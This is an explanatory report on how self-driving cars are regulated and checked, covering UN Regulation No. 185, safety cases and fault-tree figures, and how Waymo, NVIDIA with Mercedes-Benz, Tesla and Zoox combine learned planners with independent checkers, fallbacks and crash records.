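Countries voted for both versions in June 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that the vote under the 1958 agreement was unanimous, with more than half of its 62 members taking part. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the adopted draft, Regulation No. 185, on 30 July 2026. It will take effect six months after that date unless more than one fifth of the members, which means at least 13, object by the end of January 2027.

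Manufacturers will have to submit a safety case and run a safety management system. This system is a set of company procedures that governs safety from development to retirement, and auditors inspect it. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the other main duties in the draft global version. The manufacturer must define the ODD, record safety data in the car, monitor the fleet in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. The ADS must not cause a collision, and it must try to reduce the severity of any it cannot avoid.

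The draft UN rules set no numerical limits. A representative of Japan told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The rules require the car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. No crash statistics exist for such a driver, so a manufacturer must explain its choice of comparison. Proposed guidance, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would accept different methods without presuming that any is better. A manufacturer could then use the method that suits its evidence, but two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same car. The guidance is due for a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

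Work on a second phase has begun. In October 2026, Japan proposed a review of end-to-end models because outsiders cannot easily see how they reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of a crash. The UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment, and assessments that have no matching requirement. It also suggested considering rules for how an ADS should perform when expected remote support does not arrive, a problem Waymo had during a power outage.

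Approval under the UN regulation does not automatically allow driverless vehicles to use public roads, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The EU has had its own rule for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The text on EUR-Lex covers the manufacturer's safety management system, criteria for judging virtual test results and the in-use data that manufacturers must report.

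In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety rule specific to ADSs is in force. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 agreement are expected to start a national process after a vote, but may notify the UN that they cannot adopt the text. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt it. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with proposed chapters on safety cases and safety management systems, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

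### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who receives a safety case for a car like the invented one can ask:

1. Which release, vehicle and ODD does the claim cover, and did every test use them? Results from an older release need an argument for reuse.
2. What counts as a dangerous outcome, and did someone fix the target before anyone saw the results?
3. What does the checker receive from the planner's side? A shared object list, map or clock belongs in the tree as a common cause.
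4. Is each probability conditional on the failures that come before it in the tree? A checker's miss rate measured with a perfect object list does not apply when perception has failed.
5. Where did the perception errors in the tests come from, and how many errors recorded on the road belong to types that the tests lack?
6. What happens to the total if every figure takes its upper confidence limit? If only the best estimates meet the target, the claim needs more evidence or a lower level of confidence.
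7. Where does the tree count the harm from false interventions and bad stopping places?
8. Which field record would make the developer withdraw the claim, who looks for it, and does that person have the authority to stop the fleet?
9. Has anyone outside the development team tried to find a route to harm that the tree omits?

### What to redo after an update

An update rarely invalidates every part of the case, but it can affect figures for components that nobody touched:

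| Change | Figures to measure again | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New planner | λ, q and m | It may make different mistakes, and the checker may be worse at catching them |
| Retrained perception for the planner | λ, q and s | Its errors now occur in different scenes |
| Retrained perception for the checker | s and m | It may have lost the ability to detect some objects |
| New rule or priority in any part of the software | m | The rule may conflict with an existing one, as in Waymo's school bus recall |
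| New brakes, tyres or computer | m and φ | The checker and fallback rely on assumed braking and response times |
| New city, season or speed range | All | The mix of situations has changed |

The effect on s is easy to overlook. Suppose retraining halves the planner's perception errors from 200 to 100 per million hours, but removes only errors that the checker's perception would have caught. The shared errors remain at 0.1 per million hours, so s doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%. A developer who kept the old value of s would calculate 0.05 shared errors per million hours and wrongly conclude that the update had halved them.

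Stored sensor data from the staged scenes reduce the work of retesting. The developer can run all 6,000 scenes through the retrained network, but only those in which it still errs count as evidence about s. If it errs in 3,000 and the checker's perception is right in all of them, the upper limit on s is 0.1%. The developer must then search for new scenes in which the retrained network errs, including scenes that cause types of error the old network never made.

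How much of this work regulators should review is still under discussion. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that would control data, training and changes through company procedures. Authorities would not have to give a new approval for every model update, which would avoid long delays for small changes. However, an auditor who inspects only the procedures would not discover that s had doubled, so the procedures should at least require the developer to remeasure the affected figures before release.

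Conditions on the road can trigger a new evaluation even without an update. A field record may refute one of the claims, a new type of vehicle may become common, or a change in traffic law may alter how other drivers behave. Nolte and colleagues argue that any evidence that a developer has underestimated the risk must lead to a new evaluation and, if necessary, a software update. They say that a good safety culture requires the company to be able to ground the fleet in severe cases until it has dealt with the problem.

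## How deployed vehicles combine the safeguards

A fault tree needs error rates for the planner, the checker and the fallback. Companies that run automated cars publish almost none of these rates, but they do describe their designs. An outsider can compare the designs by asking which parts are learned, what checks them, and what the checker shares with them. The comparison should also cover what takes over when the checker rejects a plan, and how much of this anyone outside the company can verify.

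Waymo, Zoox and Tesla's driverless service operate at Level 4. The Mercedes-Benz CLA with NVIDIA's software is a Level 2 car, so its driver must supervise it. Nearly all information about how these systems work internally comes from the companies themselves.

### Waymo's route from sensors to a checked trajectory

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes a large learned model called the Waymo Foundation Model. The full model is too big to run in a car. Waymo therefore uses distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". By the company's account, the onboard software has the same structure as the large model and works as follows:

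1. An encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects and also embeddings, which are strings of numbers that carry learned information to later parts of the model.
2. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, it can prompt the car to take another route.
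3. A decoder uses both results to predict what other road users will do, and generates trajectories for the car. It also produces "signals for trajectory validation".
4. A separate onboard validation layer checks the trajectories.

This design lies between a modular system and a pure end-to-end model. Waymo can train all the learned parts together, but the model also outputs objects and road features that other software can compare with a trajectory.

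In August 2026, Waymo argued that a pure end-to-end model is too hard to understand to be trusted on its own, and called the validation layer "non-negotiable" for operating safely at Level 4. The layer is the checker in a safety envelope. It compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. In its description of the layer, Waymo does not say what fallback the car uses when the layer rejects a trajectory.

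### What "independent" means for an AI-based checker

Waymo calls the validation layer both "independent" and "AI-based". These descriptions are compatible because a learned checker can be separate from a learned planner. However, the layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, and the proofs for rule-based envelopes do not cover learned components. Waymo would therefore have to measure how often the learned part fails to intervene when it should and how often it intervenes when it shouldn't. Fixed limits, such as the hardest braking the tyres allow, could still be written as ordinary code.

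The checker's inputs matter more than whether it uses AI. Independence could mean several things, and each protects against a different failure:

| What is separate | What this protects against | Waymo's description |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A programming error in the planner | The layer is "separate" |
| Training | A bad driving habit that the planner has learned | The layer is AI-based, with no details of its training |
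| Perception | A pedestrian missing from the planner's object list | The foundation model supplies signals for validation |
| Sensors and computer | Dirt, damage or loss of power | No details |

The third row is the most important. If the layer relies on the foundation model's signals or object list, a pedestrian the encoder misses may be missing from both the plan and the check. In the invented fault tree, a checker that used the planner's perception left about ten times as many dangerous outcomes as one with its own perception. The December account does not establish that the layer depends on these inputs alone. The layer might also receive raw lidar data, which would reveal a solid object even if the encoder had missed it.

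Most likely, the layer is a real check on bad planning but shares at least some of the driver's perception. Waymo could settle this by publishing how often the layer accepts a dangerous trajectory when the encoder has missed an object.

### Waymo's simulator and critic

Waymo uses two further systems, a simulator and a critic, before a release reaches the road. The simulator generates traffic that reacts to the car, along with artificial camera and lidar data. The critic checks for bad driving in simulation and in recordings from the road. It covers safety, traffic law and comfort, such as how smoothly the car brakes.

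The two systems work together in two loops. In the inner loop, the driver practises in the simulator and learns by reinforcement from the critic's rewards and penalties. The outer loop starts with real driving:

1. The critic flags poor behaviour in the fleet's recordings.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the driver on them.
3. The new driver runs in the simulator, and the critic checks whether the fix worked.
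4. Waymo releases the driver only after its safety process has confirmed the absence of unreasonable risk.

Waymo argues that without a critic the driver would risk "grading its own homework". That is a good reason to have a critic, but the driver, simulator and critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model has learned little about children who climb out of queuing cars, the driver may pass the queue too fast, the simulator may rarely generate such children, and the critic may not flag the speed. Distillation can add to the problem, because a student model trained to match its teacher can also learn the teacher's mistakes.

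Waymo adapts the foundation model separately for each of the three systems, so they will not share every error. Crash reports and complaints also help because they provide evidence from outside the model. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) describes another method, in which testers stage situations where another road user starts a conflict and the vehicle must make an urgent evasive manoeuvre. These tests provide more independent evidence if people choose the scenarios from crash data than if the foundation model generates them.

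Some failures still occur on the road despite these safeguards. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that Waymo had paused freeway driving across the United States after its cars entered closed lanes.

### NVIDIA's two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

A stack is a complete set of driving software, from interpreting sensor data to controlling the car. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes two stacks running in parallel in the CLA. An end-to-end model does the core driving, while a "classical" safety stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA calls the classical stack's perception and planning "safety-certified". On the end-to-end side, it lists Alpamayo, its family of models that output a trajectory and a written explanation.

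NVIDIA has described the transfer of control in two ways. In TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler stack when confidence is low. In RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), Sarah Tariq of NVIDIA said that the car compares the two stacks' paths and picks the safer and more comfortable one, which is usually the AI's.

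These rules can produce different results. Suppose the end-to-end model mistakes a painted wall for open road with high confidence. An evaluator that uses only confidence leaves the model in control, while one that compares the paths can reject the model's path if the classical stack has detected the wall. The real evaluator may do both, and its reliability matters as much as that of either stack. Comfort must also rank strictly below safety, or the evaluator could select a smooth path through an undetected hazard over hard braking.

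RoboHorizon also reported that both stacks run on one NVIDIA Orin chip, without lidar, so a fault that stops the chip would stop both. Kani writes that the platform includes varied sensors and redundant hardware, but does not specify which parts of the CLA have a backup.

### What the supervising driver changes

Mercedes-Benz's chief executive, Ola Källenius, called the CLA's software "a very sophisticated level two system" (Constellation Research, *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, 2026). NVIDIA uses the label Level 2++, which is not an SAE level. At Level 2 the driver is the final fallback, so the classical stack does not have to bring the car to a minimal risk condition on its own.

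A driver who corrects the software's errors can hide how much riskier it would be without supervision. In an invented example, the two stacks together make one dangerous error per 1,000 hours and the driver corrects 99% of these errors, which leaves one dangerous outcome per 100,000 hours. Without a driver, the same software would cause 100 times as many. The driver may not keep correcting 99% of errors, because people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. Källenius said that he drove for more than an hour through heavy traffic without interruption. NVIDIA includes driver monitoring to detect drowsiness and distraction, but even an attentive driver cannot correct an error that appears too late. At 50 mph, the car travels about 34 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds.

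The European safety programme Euro NCAP named the car the best performer of 2025 after testing its crash protection and assistance features such as emergency braking. According to Kani, the testing company TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems. The operating system also conforms to the strictest level of ISO 26262. These results are evidence about the features, electronics and development process, but they do not show how often the evaluator chooses the wrong stack.

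Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, describes NVIDIA's plan for a Level 4 robotaxi that also runs both stacks in parallel, but without a driver. That car will need both a fallback that can stop it safely and evidence from tests in which no driver corrects its errors.

NVIDIA also suggests that developers use one large model, the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super, both to teach smaller onboard models and to evaluate driving during development. A developer who uses it for both risks the same shared blind spots as Waymo. In closed-loop simulation on 913 reconstructed scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50 ± 0.13, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for a smaller predecessor. These ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether the larger model drives better.

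### Tesla's case for cameras

Tesla relies on cameras without lidar, and most observers understand its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software to be largely end-to-end. DSHR's Blog (2026), which is critical of the company, quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, calling lidar "a fool's errand" and saying that anyone who relies on it is "doomed". These remarks include no technical argument.

A camera-only car is cheaper because it has fewer kinds of sensor, and Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) gives a price of $29,990 for the two-seat Cybercab. DSHR's Blog notes that lidar is now standard on most Chinese electric cars, which weakens the cost argument. A camera-only car also never has to resolve a conflict between camera and lidar data, but its camera still makes errors and it has one fewer way to detect them.

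Tesla can train an end-to-end model on data from a large fleet of customer cars, but such a model is still hard to inspect. The sources here do not show whether Tesla runs a separate checker or a second channel on its driverless cars.

Waymo says it uses several types of sensors because each compensates for the others' weaknesses, such as cameras' poor performance in heavy rain, fog or dust. A camera-only car can run different detector models, but none can detect a pedestrian who doesn't appear in the images, so the car must slow down, stop or avoid driving in those conditions.

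Waymo says its 200 million miles make it "clear" that safe driverless operation at scale needs more than cameras. Its record is strong evidence that its own system works, but much weaker evidence that a camera-only system cannot work, because Waymo did not drive those miles with cameras alone.

### Tesla's driverless record

Tesla can now test its case with driverless cars. *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (Kothari) lists eight cities in Texas and Florida with service in November 2026. The service uses Model Ys and, in Austin and Dallas, also the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla also carries passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, but drivers supervise those cars. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) counted 1,507 Tesla and 1,321 Waymo vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas, though not all of them necessarily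 carry passengers.

Tesla's first robotaxi safety report covers 5 million kilometres (3.11 million miles) to 18 October 2026. According to *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Tesla reported no crashes with injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injuries and four crashes with airbag deployments over the same distance.

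By the 3.0/T rule, the upper limit on each kind of crash is 0.96 per million miles. Tesla's estimates for human drivers correspond to about 2.9 injuries and 1.3 airbag crashes per million miles, so if the benchmark is fair, chance would not easily explain either result. Chance could easily explain the absence of serious injuries, because at the human rate in Waymo's cities, an average driver would have a 52% probability of no such crash in 3.11 million miles.

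Whether the benchmark is fair is hard to judge. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an AI-assisted article, reported that Tesla limits the service to low-speed streets and parking lots and that the total excludes miles with a safety monitor. The median speed before impact was 1 mph in the 43 robotaxi crashes Tesla has reported to the regulator. Human drivers who kept to the same streets and speeds would also have fewer injuries than the average driver.

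Critics who also count minor crashes reach a very different conclusion. DSHR's Blog quotes the journalist Fred Lambert's estimate that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board. Both results could be right, since a car can hit many kerbs and posts without injuring anyone. The results also cover different periods and different proportions of driving with a safety monitor.

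The iXBT article also mentions the claim that FSD is seven times safer than a human driver over 16 billion kilometres. The driverless fleet has covered only 5 million kilometres, so people must have supervised almost all of that distance. As with the CLA, the figure measures the software and its drivers together.

Tesla's remote workers can drive a stuck car. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* cites Electrek's count of five collisions after remote operators took control, including one with a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla does not disclose how often remote workers drive its cars, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate. Waymo's remote workers instead send suggestions that the car can reject. The company told a US senator in February 2026 that trained staff could also move a blocked car at up to 2 mph, but had never done so outside training. A remote driver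 can free a car that its planner cannot, but this fallback depends on a video link and a person's judgement.

### Zoox and a checker with its own perception

Zoox, which Amazon owns, describes a more clearly separate channel. Its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals and began carrying paying passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026. According to the company's text, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), the main software handles perception, prediction and planning, while an additional layer checks the planned trajectory with "its own perception and algorithms" and can intervene.

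According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, the company's Collision Avoidance System runs parallel to the main AI and processes raw sensor data to find obstacles along the intended path. It combines interpretable geometric algorithms with deep learning. The geometric algorithms could detect a solid object that the main network fails to recognise, which a checker that used the main object list would miss. The advertisement also refers to the vehicle's sensor suite, so the two channels probably share at least some sensors. A dirty lens or a calibration error could then affect both.

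Zoox had to rely on analysis more than Waymo did, because its robotaxi has no controls for a safety driver. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) quotes its vice president Qi Hommes on choosing simulation and data over "driving a lot of miles". The company estimates the miles per collision, injury and death for the whole service:

1. Optimisation searches simulated scenarios for likely collisions, and further runs explore variations of the dangerous ones.
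2. Zoox weights the results by how often its fleet meets each situation.
3. Tests on recorded drives, on closed courses and with injected hardware faults add other evidence.
4. Engineers add the risks from the vehicle, and from mistakes by remote workers or failures of their tools.
5. The total must meet the target before any safety-relevant change goes into service.

This resembles the fault tree, and including human and hardware errors is a strength. Because a total can hide rare emergencies, Zoox also keeps a separate set of collision-avoidance tests in which the car must do at least as well as a competent human driver. However, the estimate depends on the search, which may miss a whole type of failure.

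Hommes said 3 million real miles gave Zoox "quite a high confidence" in its prediction. That distance is enough to check the predicted rate of ordinary collisions, but not of deaths. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) notes that Zoox publishes neither the size of its target nor the rate its fleet achieves. Axios adds that the framework is not an independent certification.

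Zoox's recalls show that an incident can reveal little about a checker. In April 2024, two motorcycles hit Zoox test cars from behind after the cars braked unnecessarily hard. In one case, according to a Zoox filing with NHTSA, the software wrongly anticipated a collision. This looks like a false intervention, but the filing's chronology does not show whether the main planner or the collision checker braked the car.

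A year later, an empty robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* attributes the problem to an overconfident prediction of another vehicle's behaviour at speeds above 40 mph. A checker with separate perception may not prevent this, since both channels may detect the vehicle but wrongly predict what it will do.

Another recall concerned software that could lose track of a person lying right beside a stopped robotaxi before the vehicle drove off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) mentions a parallel system that detects impacts and alerts remote workers. That system would help only if the person was there because of a collision.

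The Next Web also reports that Zoox had to recall all 105 of its robotaxis in July 2026 because one had entered a fire scene without recognising the thick smoke. Smoke is not a solid obstacle, so a geometric check for objects in the path might well accept the trajectory. A better collision checker may not fix this, because the car needs a way to detect smoke and a rule about it.

### The four designs compared

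The table summarises what the companies and regulators have disclosed. "Unclear" means that the sources here do not settle the point.

| | Waymo | Mercedes-Benz CLA with NVIDIA | Tesla driverless service | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation level | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| What is learned | Perception, prediction, planning and part of the check | The end-to-end stack; learning in the classical stack is unclear | Probably most of the driving | Much of the main AI and part of the collision checker |
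| What checks it | Onboard validation layer | Classical stack and an evaluator | Unclear | Collision checker with its own perception |
| What they share | Probably some perception | One chip and probably cameras | Unclear | Probably some sensors |
| What takes over | Onboard fallback unclear; remote advice | Classical stack, then the driver | Onboard fallback unclear; remote driving | Checker can intervene; hardware backups; remote advice |
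| What outsiders can verify | Crash data and recalls | Ratings and certificates for parts of the system | Crash reports, some with redacted accounts | Published method, crash reports and recalls |

In principle, Zoox's separate perception guards against missing a pedestrian more directly than Waymo's validation layer appears to, but Waymo has far stronger evidence of results on the road. The table therefore cannot serve as a safety ranking of the four designs. It also omits some designs, such as Mobileye's, which gives the roles of primary, guardian and fallback to different systems.

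### What public data cannot separate

Waymo's record of about three crashes with serious injuries in 271 million driverless miles reflects the performance of the whole vehicle. The record would be the same if the learned driver alone would have caused 3,000 such crashes and the validation layer stopped 99.9% of them, or if the driver alone would have caused three and the layer stopped none. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart without knowing how often the layer intervened and what would have happened otherwise.

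Comparing companies does not solve this, because their fleets differ in almost everything at once. If Tesla and Waymo had different crash rates on the same streets, the cause could be lidar, the checker, the training data or the cars' usual speed. The companies would have to publish results for each safeguard:

- For testing before release, outsiders see the defects that lead to recalls, but not the defects that the company found and fixed in time. They would need the number of serious defects found at each stage, including those found only on the road.
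- For the checker, they would need its interventions per million miles, the share that simulation shows to have been necessary, and the dangerous proposals that it missed.
- For a second perception channel, they would need the number of objects that each channel missed and the number that both missed.
- For the fallback, they would need the number of times it took over and the outcome, including harmful stops and delayed remote answers.

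A company could also replay the same situations with one safeguard switched off. If a simulated car has 50 collisions without the checker and 5 with it, the checker prevented 90% of the collisions in those situations. The accuracy of this result would still depend on realistic traffic and sensor data, and on including situations absent from the training data of both the driving system and the simulator.
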